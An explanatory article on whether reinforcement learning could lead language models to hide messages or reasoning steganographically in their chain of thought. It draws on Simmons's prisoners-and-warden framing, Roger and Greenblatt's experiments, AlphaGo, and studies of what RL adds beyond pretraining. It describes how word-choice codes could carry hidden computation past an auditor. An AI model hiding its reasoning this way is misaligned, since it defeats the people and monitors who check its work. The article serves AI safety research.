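# Steganography in language models trained with reinforcement learning

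## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that only a reader who knows the code can recover it. In the fourth century BC, the Greek writer Aeneas the Tactician described marking the letters of a harmless text (the cover text) with secret ink. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce enormous amounts of ordinary-looking text. Since about 2022, AI safety researchers have asked whether a model could come to hide messages in its writing without being taught to.

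In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt (2023) gave a two-sentence argument that training could teach language models steganography. Humans hardly ever reason in hidden codes, so a model that only imitates human writing has almost no examples to copy. But developers also train models on outputs the models generate, rewarding the ones that do well, and this can teach behaviour that is rare in human text. Their precedent was AlphaGo, a Go program that became better than the people whose games it had learned from. They wrote that language models might similarly learn steganography "if they are able to explore their way into it". Much of the difficulty lies in whether models can discover steganography through exploration.

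The question matters because many models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This helps them get hard problems right and lets people or other programs check how they reached the answer. If the choice of words also encodes some other calculation, people who check the written steps learn much less than they think.

### Two prisoners and a warden

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, gave the problem its standard form in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages because he hopes to fool one of them with a forgery, but he reads every message and passes on only those that look innocent. Encryption wouldn't help the prisoners, because unreadable text would make him suspicious. They have to hide their plans in what look like ordinary letters.

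Two wordings are enough to hide a message. Suppose the prisoners agreed before their arrest that "I'm hungry" means tonight and "I could use a snack" means not tonight. The warden would read either sentence as a complaint about the food. The choice between them carries one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. Ten such choices in one letter would carry ten bits, enough to pick out one of 1,024 prearranged messages, and every sentence could still look ordinary.

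Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, built the same thing out of ciphertexts. His setting was the verification of a nuclear test ban, where the host of the communication channel can decrypt each message to check that it contains only what both sides agreed. In his example, two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same permitted message. The host decrypts whichever one is sent and correctly concludes that the message contains nothing else. The intended receiver also looks at which ciphertext was sent, and so learns one extra bit.

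Censors in the US post office met the problem during the Second World War, when they reworded telegrams. One of them changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?"

### How a model writes, and what training changes

*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) defines a language model simply as something that takes some text and estimates how it will probably continue. The model has a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability of coming next. To write, the computer draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. If only one next word makes sense, it gets nearly all the probability, but where several would do, chance decides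 among them, and the choice of word could carry a bit.

The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Researchers call the model a "policy" when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. Training changes the policy in two different ways.

Pretraining comes first. The developer runs the model over a vast quantity of human text, much of it from the web, and adjusts it so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued, as web pages do, with the governor of Florida,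 a law on internet gambling, and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. A base model reproduces the habits of human text about as often as they occur in that text, so if people almost never write in hidden codes, a good base model almost never will either.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on text it generates itself. The developer gives the model a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and samples several complete outputs, called rollouts. A program or another model scores each one. The training algorithm then makes the text in high-scoring rollouts more probable and the text in low-scoring ones less probable, and the process repeats with the updated model. Training can reinforce any behaviour that appears in a rollout and scores well, even if no human document contains it and nobody can describe it. Researchers call the sampling of varied outputs exploration, because it is how training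 finds new behaviours.

Often the score depends only on the final result, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, which is called an outcome reward. In the basic set-up that Lambert describes, the whole completion gets one score, so the update does not distinguish the tokens that contributed to the result from those that did not. If a rollout reached the right answer by sound algebra and happened to open with "Let us see", training makes both more probable. Over many rollouts, the effects on such incidental features mostly cancel out, except for features that correlate with success.

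Training a model to maximize a score can move its writing far from normal text. Many developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward. This penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, typically the same model before reinforcement learning began. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the model can still pursue reward, but is penalized for making likely what was unlikely under the reference model. The penalty depends on probabilities, not meaning. For example, if the reference model is equally likely to write "I'm hungry" and "I could use a snack", a model that always writes the second is penalized, even if no human reader would care. Developers choose how heavily to weight the penalty, and some leave it out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites recent work that drops it on the grounds that it restricts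 models too much when they reason at length.

### Hidden messages, hidden computations and private notation

People use the word "steganography" for several things a model might do. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) separates three behaviours, which can be illustrated with a model that has to add up a long column of numbers.

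In steganographic messaging, the model already has the total of a list of numbers and hides it in a cover text, such as a paragraph about gardening. In steganographic reasoning, the model does not have the total yet and uses the cover text to work it out. It hides the first subtotal in the gardening paragraph, reads it back a sentence later, adds the next number, hides the new subtotal, and repeats this until it has added every number. In encoded reasoning, the model works through the sum step by step in a notation that people cannot read, without a cover text. A reader would not understand the notation but would see immediately that it meant something.

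Earlier papers use these terms differently. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses "encoded reasoning" for a form of steganography in which punctuation, word choice or phrasing carries information that helps the model but that human readers cannot make out. Roger and Greenblatt adopted the term, and what they call "encoded reasoning" is "steganographic reasoning" in the three-way scheme. Usage still varies. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) treats "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning as the same thing.

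An experiment in Roger and Greenblatt's 2023 paper illustrates their idea. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer political questions the way the user would like. The model had to infer the user's politics from a biography that gave a birth year, an age at some presidential election, and whether the user liked the winner. This required an intermediate step, working out the election year. When the model had to answer immediately, it agreed with the user 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 80% when it learned to begin with one of 18 bland introductory sentences, a different one for each election year. A randomly chosen introduction gave no such gain, so the benefit came from the match between sentence and year. However, the model failed to learn the code properly in two of the six training runs.

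This shows that a model can use a hidden step to do better at a task. But Roger and Greenblatt devised the code themselves and taught it to the model with 2,000 worked examples, so the result doesn't show whether a model would find a code on its own under reinforcement learning. They think it might because of the AlphaGo argument.

A hidden message also needs a reader, and in that experiment the reader was the same model, generating later text. Each new token depends on everything already in the text, so a mark in the first sentence can affect the tenth. The number of layers in a network limits how many steps it can do in sequence in one pass. A model that writes a result down and reads it back can do more, up to a limit that Roger and Greenblatt put at the number of layers times the number of tokens. Without a readable record, a checker would be unable to see most of those steps.

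The reader could also be another copy of the same model, working on a different part of the same task, or a different model altogether. Anwar and colleagues call it steganographic communication when one model hides information for others to decode. In their version of Simmons's story, the prisoners become a sender and a receiver, and the warden becomes an auditor. The prisoners had to agree on their code before they were arrested. A model that reads its own text does not need a prior agreement, because the writer and the reader are the same network and training adjusts both at once. The same is true of identical copies, but a different model would have to get the code some other way.

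### Where the argument came from

Alex Ray raised this worry before the 2023 paper, in *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2022), a post on a discussion forum for AI safety research. Ray named two factors. The first was the spare freedom in language, which Ray called its "null space". A writer can say they are hungry in many ways, and can also vary punctuation, spelling, capital letters and word order without changing the apparent content. The second was optimisation pressure. Training pushes a model towards whatever raises the final score, including patterns in the wording, whether or not a person could understand them.

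Ray imagined a model that sees a clue to the answer at the first step of a chain of thought but not at the later steps. Training keeps the chains that end well and trains the model on them. At first the small variations in wording are noise. If some of that noise happens to go along with the clue, and therefore with success, training strengthens the connection, and the later steps can begin to make use of it. (The essayist Gwern Branwen has also described how a code might begin this way.)

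None of these steps requires a plan. Ray said explicitly that the model need not be deceiving anyone or have any notion of what other minds know. The example of Simmons's prisoners is misleading in this one respect, because they know about the warden and intend to fool him. A code that came out of training could instead form the way a footpath forms across a lawn, through repeated use and without anyone designing it.

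Roger and Greenblatt added the comparison with AlphaGo, which started from human games but went on to play better than humans. The comparison answers an obvious objection to Ray's story, that a model that starts by imitating human text has no apparent reason to produce steganography, because human text contains practically none. They also suggested that hiding reasoning steps might help a model when training rewards correct answers but penalises some of the steps that lead to them, either because the steps take up too much room or because they are not what the user expects to see. They did not think the models of 2023 were doing this. Lanham and colleagues had reworded models' chains of thought and found that the models did about as well as before, which would be surprising if the exact wording had carried a code.

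### What would have to be true

"Like AlphaGo" covers a lot of ground. For steganography to arise in the way Roger and Greenblatt suggested, all of the following would have to hold:

1. Reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that is rare in human text.
2. Ordinary-looking text has room for a code.
3. Exploration can reach a code, so that training has something to reward.
4. Reward favours the code over plain statement.
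5. The model can execute the code, writing it and reading it back while the cover text stays good.

AlphaGo is evidence that training can go beyond human examples. But a Go program writes no cover text and gains nothing by disguising a good move, so AlphaGo is not evidence about how much hidden information prose can carry or what is rewarded in a chain of thought. The claims also have to hold for the same code in the same training run. A code simple enough for a model to find may carry too little information to earn any reward, while one that carries a lot may be too intricate for any amount of sampling to find.

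The argument should treat exploration as a separate claim. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed, and after two failures with the key, a hammer is more likely to work. They then applied reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, comparing each attempt with a group of others at the same puzzle. With small groups, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch to the hammer when the original games had shown the switch in 1 of 23 such decisions. None of 90 runs learned it when the games had shown it in 1 of 232 or fewer. In those runs, training made the switch even rarer because it kept rewarding the key, which usually works.

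With four to eight times the sampling budget, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch. Success depended on how many groups were expected to contain at least one attempt that switched and won, and a run had even odds at about 35 such groups. These models are tiny, and their puzzle involves nothing hidden. But the result suggests that whether models are "able to explore their way into" a code depends on how often the base model produces the beginnings of one and how many rollouts the developer can pay for. A code is probably harder to find than the strategy in this puzzle, because writing one earns no reward until later text makes use of it.

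Almost as soon as Ray published the post, a commenter challenged the claim about reward, asking why a model that already has a relevant fact at the first step would not simply write it down. This is a good question for many tasks, because the model learned to read and write plain English in pretraining, and a code would need to have some advantage over it.

Schulz and colleagues found that models learn to hide a given message far more readily than they learn to compute through hidden marks, so success at the first task is weak evidence that a model can do the second. They also report that, as of September 2026, nobody had observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. They list three possible explanations: training has so far put little direct pressure on the chain of thought that would reward hiding, models have too little control over what they write there, or the skill is hard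 to learn.

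## What AlphaGo learned beyond human games

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player has around 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts around 150 turns, so no computer can check every line of play. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

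The finished AlphaGo outplayed the people it had learned from, as Roger and Greenblatt wrote. But it had several parts, and DeepMind trained only one of them the way developers now train language models.

### Imitation, self-play and search

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo's training began with imitation. DeepMind took 160,000 games from an online Go server, all played by people ranked six to nine dan (the top grades there), and trained a neural network to predict the human's next move in each of roughly 30 million positions. On games it had not seen, the network predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. This stage corresponds to pretraining because the network gives every legal move a probability, as a language model does with tokens.

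In the next stage, self-play, a copy of the imitating network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. It received an outcome reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and nothing before the game ended. After a day and about 1.3 million games, the new network won more than 80% of its games against the imitating one. Without looking ahead at all, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a two-dan program that simulated 100,000 continuations before every move.

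Despite these big gains, the network was probably still weaker than the human players it had learned from. On the paper's rating scale, a one-dan advantage gives a player roughly a 79% chance of winning. The network beat a two-dan program 85% of the time and the imitating network 80% of the time, which puts it, by a rough estimate, between three and five dan. The human players were six dan or higher. This network is the part of AlphaGo whose training most resembles that of today's language models.

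The third stage produced a "value network", which estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on the human games, but the network memorised their results and did much worse on new positions. DeepMind then generated 30 million new games and took one position from each. In each game, the imitating network played up to a randomly chosen point, the computer made one random legal move, and the self-play network finished the game for both sides. The random move added variety by producing positions that neither network would normally have reached.

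Finally, a tree search combined the parts. Before each real move, AlphaGo simulated a large number of continuations. At every step of a simulation, it followed the move with the highest total of

average result so far + c × P × √n / (1 + N)

where P is the probability that a move-predicting network gives the move, N is how often the search has already tried it, n is how often the search has tried all the moves in that position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for exploration. It starts high for moves the network rates as likely, and shrinks as the search tries them. To judge where a simulation had led, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game that a small, fast network played out to the end. It then played whichever move the search had tried most.

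DeepMind took P from the network that imitated human players because it worked better in the search than the self-play network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues write that this was "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning settles on the single best one. However, the value network, which judged positions, worked better when it was trained on the self-play network's games.

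AlphaGo's final design complicates the analogy because it still used the network trained to imitate human games to steer the search towards some moves and away from others. The network trained further with reinforcement learning was better at Go but worse at guiding the search, possibly because it had become too narrow. If language models narrow in the same way, training would raise their scores while reducing the variety of what they try, making them less likely to discover any behaviour that the base model hardly ever produces. Human games also contained the right kind of variety for finding good moves, whereas human text varies enormously in its phrasing but contains almost no examples of steganographic reasoning.

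### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui as saying that the move "goes against all conventional teaching".

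Google announced after the match that the chance of a human playing the move was 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui said that this number came from AlphaGo's own calculations, so it is presumably an estimate by the network that imitates human players, not a count from human games. It does not mean that no human could have found the move. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, played three days later, which won him his only victory.

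Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, inferred by elimination from AlphaGo's published design that the value network, which learned from self-play, found move 37. The 2016 paper came out before the match, so it doesn't cover the move. The network trained to imitate human players rated the move as very unlikely, so another part of the system must have rated it very highly. Bailey ruled out the fast network that played out the quick games because it had also learned from human moves.

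The version that played Lee differed a little from the published one. According to DeepMind's later account, the team trained its value network on games that the whole program, including the search, had played against itself, and repeated this several times. If anything, that strengthens Bailey's conclusion. But the search still had to try the move before it could find that the move was good. By the formula above, if all moves kept turning out equally good, the search would divide its simulations roughly in proportion to P, and a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would first be tried after about 10,000 simulations. After that, a high value would lead the search to return to it.

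Self-play taught AlphaGo to rate the move as good, and search kept it examining the move. A language model that simply samples its next word has no such evaluation or search to draw on at that moment. Bailey adds that AlphaGo might not have discovered the move, because self-play might never have explored moves of this kind.

### AlphaGo Zero

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the human games from training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and played only against itself. A single network produced both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win.

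The search, which the first AlphaGo's policy training had done without, now became part of the training. For every move of every game, the program ran 1,600 simulations, which usually led to a much better choice than the network's own first guess. Training then pulled the network towards the search's choices by minimising

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small charge for large weights. Here z is the actual result of the game, v is the network's prediction of it, π is the share of visits the search gave each move, and p is the network's own probabilities. The first term improves the prediction of the winner, and the second makes the network more likely to pick straight away what the search took 1,600 simulations to pick. The better network then makes the next search better.

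A search of 1,600 simulations would normally never try a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. DeepMind addressed this by mixing random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, giving the noise a quarter of the total weight. Any legal move might then be tried, though the search could still reject it.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. A larger network that trained for 40 days then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master. Master used the same learning method but had started from human games, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

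DeepMind also trained a network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's purely to imitate human experts. It predicted 60.4% of the human moves in its test set, a record at the time, and was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves. It was also the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. Because AlphaGo Zero became stronger despite predicting human moves less accurately, Silver and colleagues suggest that its strategy may differ in kind from human play.

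AlphaGo Zero independently discovered several standard *joseki*, corner sequences that Go players have refined over many centuries. After 47 hours of training, the one it played most often was also common among professionals, but it later switched to a variation nobody had known. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) describes professionals copying AlphaGo's unfamiliar openings in tournaments, even though no one fully understood why some of them worked.

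This makes AlphaGo Zero a stronger precedent than the program Roger and Greenblatt cited. Much of what the program learned through search also ended up in the network itself, which addresses the worry that only the search was superhuman. Without any search, the trained network was rated 3,055, above the 2,908 DeepMind used for Fan Hui, although the full program reached 5,185.

Language models start by imitating humans, and in one respect this leaves them worse off than AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights. In the position before move 37, a network with random weights would give every legal move a chance of very roughly 1 in 300. The network trained to imitate human players gave move 37 a chance of 1 in 10,000, so learning from humans had made the move about thirty times less likely to be tried. Language models can't avoid this by starting from random weights, because random strings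 of tokens would practically never earn a reward.

### Go and text compared

A program that learns Go by playing itself has advantages that a model learning to write mostly lacks. Knowing the exact rules is probably the least important of these. AlphaGo Zero used the rules to work out where any imagined sequence of moves would lead, and who had won at the end. But David Silver, who led the work, said in *Playing With, and Against, Computers* (Communications of the ACM) that a later program, MuZero, became superhuman at Go just as quickly without being told the rules. In text, the rule for what happens next is trivial anyway, since each new token goes on the end, but it is hard to judge how good the result is.

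Every game of Go has a winner, which the final position determines. A mathematics problem with a known answer gives a language model a similarly clear reward signal, but an essay does not. Neither task rewards a hidden code directly, so a code can earn reward only by changing something that is scored, such as the answer.

Search makes more difference. In the basic form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model makes an unlikely choice about as often as its probability implies. Choices that have rarely been tried get no bonus, and the model doesn't test a choice before committing to it. Trying out several approaches within its chain of thought can serve some of the same purpose. Developers can also add search to training, and Hassabis writes that Google's latest Gemini language models use some of the techniques from AlphaGo, though he doesn't say which.

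Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, point out that the program always learns from the strongest player available, itself. An equally strong opponent also keeps wins and losses in balance, so training can always distinguish good play from bad. A fixed set of problems, by contrast, does not get harder as the model improves. Once a language model solves them all by reasoning in plain English, every rollout gets the same score, and using a hidden code cannot raise it.

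The biggest difference, though, is in how the first small steps are rewarded. In the *David Silver* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Silver describes self-play as a "micro discovery" repeated millions of times, in which the program tries something, finds that it works, and starts using it. This works because even a slightly better move wins slightly more games, whether or not the opponent has seen the move before or understands it.

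A code is different because it helps only if something later in the text uses it. Suppose a model adding up a column of numbers writes "so" when a subtotal is even and "thus" when it is odd. If nothing later depends on which word it used, the habit doesn't improve the final answer, and nothing in training favors it. If later steps do depend on the word but the model picks it at random, the dependence is useless or harmful, and training will tend to remove it. Each half of the code may bring no reward until the other half is present. Unlike move 37, the words themselves can be common, but they rarely correlate with both a hidden fact and a later step that uses it. Alex Ray's 2022 story gets around this problem by supposing that some of the random variation in wording happens to correlate with success.

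Some patterns in Go help a player only if the player carries them through. In a ladder, one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, and each side has only one sensible move at every step. If the chase reaches the edge of the board, the attacker captures all the stones. If it runs into another of the defender's stones, the attacker's position is usually ruined. Human beginners learn ladders in their first lessons because someone explains them. AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training, which surprised its developers. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) mentions that ELF OpenGo, which was trained by the same general method, often mishandled them. The 2016 AlphaGo never had to discover ladders, because DeepMind gave its networks the outcome of each one as an input. AlphaGo Zero probably learned them late because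 half-understanding a ladder helps little and can lose the game. If so, learning ladders is the closest thing in Go to the problem of starting a code, and self-play did eventually solve it with the help of search and millions of games.

In one respect, a code would be easier for training to find than Move 37. Move 37 was a particular move in a particular position, whereas countless codes would work equally well for a language model, and training would need to find only one. For example, "so" could stand for either even or odd.

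### What self-play missed

Silver is optimistic that this kind of training reliably finds what there is to find. The early AlphaGo made persistent errors in judging certain positions, which he called "delusions". His team collected 100 such positions, and AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned to judge all of them correctly through more of the same training. Silver told Communications of the ACM that when the team started again from new random weights, the program corrected the same errors in roughly the same order. This result counts against Bailey's suggestion that discoveries like move 37 were largely luck.

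*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an error that, unlike the 100 known ones, nobody had noticed before. KataGo, among the strongest Go programs in the world, also learned mainly from self-play. The researchers trained another program specifically to beat it, and this opponent found a weakness involving stones that form a ring. Exploiting the weakness wins games consistently, doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves, and works even when the top programs search very deeply. KataGo could have won games against itself this way, but it did not learn to, even though its self-play had exact rules, a clear winner, a search before each move and a perfectly matched opponent.

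AlphaGo and its successors therefore show that reinforcement learning is not limited to what appears in human data. The fact that people don't write steganographically is not enough to rule out steganography in language models, since the same reasoning failed for Go. But the Go programs do not show that training will find any given rare behaviour, even one that would be rewarded, and training has less to help it discover a code in prose than a ring of stones on a board. Roger and Greenblatt also wrote in the same paper that steganographic reasoning might be very hard for language models to learn.

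## Whether reinforcement learning takes language models beyond pretraining

AlphaGo surpassed the human play it learned from with the help of search and self-play, but most reinforcement learning on language models uses neither. Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything new or only makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If training can only strengthen what the base model occasionally does, a hidden code must appear in the base model's writing before training can reinforce it.

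### What an update can reach

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to an output y, and r(y) for the reward that y earns. Training tries to raise the average reward, which is the sum of π(y) × r(y) over every possible output. The direction in which to move the model's weights, called the policy gradient, is

Σ π(y) × r(y) × ∇log π(y)

where ∇log π(y) is the direction that raises the probability of y fastest. No computer can add this up over every possible text, so the training algorithm samples a group of G rollouts and uses them as an estimate:

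change in weights = η × (1/G) × Σ Aᵢ × ∇log π(yᵢ)

Here η is a small step size. Aᵢ, the "advantage" of rollout i, is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is the basic form of GRPO, which most of the experiments below use.

The estimate includes only outputs that the model sampled, so training cannot directly reinforce an output that never comes up, however much reward it would have earned. If one of the eight rollouts in a group is right, it gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the others get about −0.4 each. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix the case where all eight are wrong.

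How likely is a rare behaviour to come up at all? If it has probability p in each rollout, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a behaviour appears once in a million rollouts and each training step uses 8,192 rollouts, the chance of seeing it in any one step is about 0.8%. Over 1,000 steps, or 8,192,000 rollouts, the chance rises to 99.97%, with about eight appearances expected. For a behaviour that appears once in a billion rollouts, the chance over the whole run is only 0.8%.

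Eight appearances are not much to learn from. Each helps only if it scores better than the rest of its group, and around 120 steps of unrelated updates separate it from the next. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' key-and-hammer models needed about 35 rewarded groups for even odds. One lucky rollout probably isn't enough for a large model, though the number it needs could be quite different from 35.

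However, p can change during training. A model computes the probability of every text from the same weights, so an update that favours one sampled proof also favours similar proofs that the model has never written. Probabilities also multiply along a text. If a solution takes ten independent choices and the model gets each one right a quarter of the time, the whole solution has a probability of about one in a million. If training on easier problems raises each choice to one half, the solution's probability rises to 1 in 1,024, and a single step of 8,192 rollouts should produce it about eight times. Training can therefore reach outputs that were too unlikely to be sampled when it started, as long as the improvements along the way earn reward.

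### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how far reinforcement learning takes models beyond pretraining using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Training has probably added an ability if the trained model solves problems that its base model fails hundreds of times, but if the base model eventually solves them too, training has mainly made an existing solution more frequent.

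They compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to AIME, a hard competition for American high-school students. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics with diagrams, but there the starting models had already had some training beyond pretraining.

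The trained models were well ahead on the first attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and measured it as training went on:

| Training step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
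|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model's first-attempt success rate on the training problems more than quadrupled, but the range of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly. In another comparison, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

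A model given hundreds of attempts may sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one chain of thought was sound. They also found that the base model already gave fairly high probability to the solutions the trained model wrote. They concluded that current training leaves a model's reasoning ability "bounded" by that of its base model. They suggest this is because nearly everything a model samples follows patterns learned in pretraining, and samples that don't are mostly nonsense and score badly. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

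Later studies found much the same. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) studied 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each trained from a model that already reasoned at length. Yang took each trained model's score on problems its starting model had failed in all eight attempts, and subtracted the starting model's score on problems the trained model had failed in all eight. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, just 3.5% still counted as gains after Yang sampled more answers or read the existing ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve every one within 64 attempts. However, it also found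 a modest real gain in reasoning from longer training.

### The invisible leash

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) states the claim mathematically. A language model never gives a token zero probability, so it can in principle produce any finite text even before reinforcement learning. But many correct solutions are so improbable that no realistic amount of sampling would find them.

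Let q(y) be the base model's probability for an output y, and let c be its total probability of answering correctly. Among all policies that reach a given higher success rate, the one that moves least from the base model (by the measure that the KL penalty uses) is

π(y) = q(y) × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

where r(y) is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, β sets how strongly reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Anything with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. All correct outputs grow by the same factor, and that factor can never exceed 1/c.

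Suppose a model solves a problem by plain reasoning in 10% of its rollouts, and by an equally correct coded route in one rollout per million. Both can grow at most tenfold, so the coded route reaches at most one in 100,000 rollouts and remains far rarer than plain English. If plain reasoning never works on that problem, c is one in a million and the coded route can grow a millionfold. In this idealised picture, a rare code takes over only where plain reasoning fails or earns less reward. Real training works from samples, so outputs that aren't sampled can also lose probability to those that are.

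Wu and colleagues also counted the problems each model gained and lost, allowing from about 1,000 to 16,000 attempts per problem in their main comparisons. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained for unusually long, solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved but lost 175 that the starting model had solved. Every model they tested lost more problems than it gained.

Even so, making a rare behaviour common can be a large change. On one graph-colouring task, the starting model solved almost none of the puzzles on its first attempt, but 90% of them given 4,096 attempts. An earlier version of ProRL solved 88% on the first attempt. A hidden code that the base model almost never used could therefore still be a concern if training made it common.

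These tests also do not detect very rare behaviour. If a model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. A code that could appear in answers to any prompt could turn up anywhere in the training run, and at a rate of 1 in 2,700 it would appear about 3,000 times in the eight-million-rollout run above.

### New skills from old parts

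*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that training can create new abilities by improving old ones. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it gets all five right 0.24% of the time and will probably fail every one of 128 attempts. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it gets all five right about 17% of the time.

To test this, they invented four systems of symbolic arithmetic, including sums in a cipher and moves on a Rubik's Cube. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of up to 12 billion parameters on single operations only, then gave them problems needing two to five operations in a row. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60%. The training also made some models, especially Llama and Gemma, worse at single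 operations they had already mastered.

This dispute is partly about terminology. A solution with a probability of 0.24% would appear about 20 times in 8,192 attempts, so Wu and colleagues would probably say the base model could already produce it. But the models learned to solve longer problems without being rewarded for them, and a count of sampled outputs misses this kind of indirect gain. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale. Compared with training on single problems, training on pairs of problems joined together raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

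Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, ran an experiment that is closer to the case of a code. Three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters learned to perform each of two operations on five-digit strings almost perfectly: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. None of them solved any of the 150 test problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts at each. Qu then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only completely correct solutions to mixed problems.

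Two of the models learned nothing. The third, Gemma-3-1B, went from solving 0% of problems on its first attempt to solving 48%. Qu found in its logs that before training it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these rare successes were apparently enough for it to start learning. Worked examples of mixed problems also helped the models start learning. With 100 examples, one of the two models that had failed started at 6% and reached 45%.

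A difference in what was rewarded explains the contrast with Wang and colleagues. Their models were rewarded for each individual operation and could already combine operations, while Qu's models were rewarded only when the whole combination worked.

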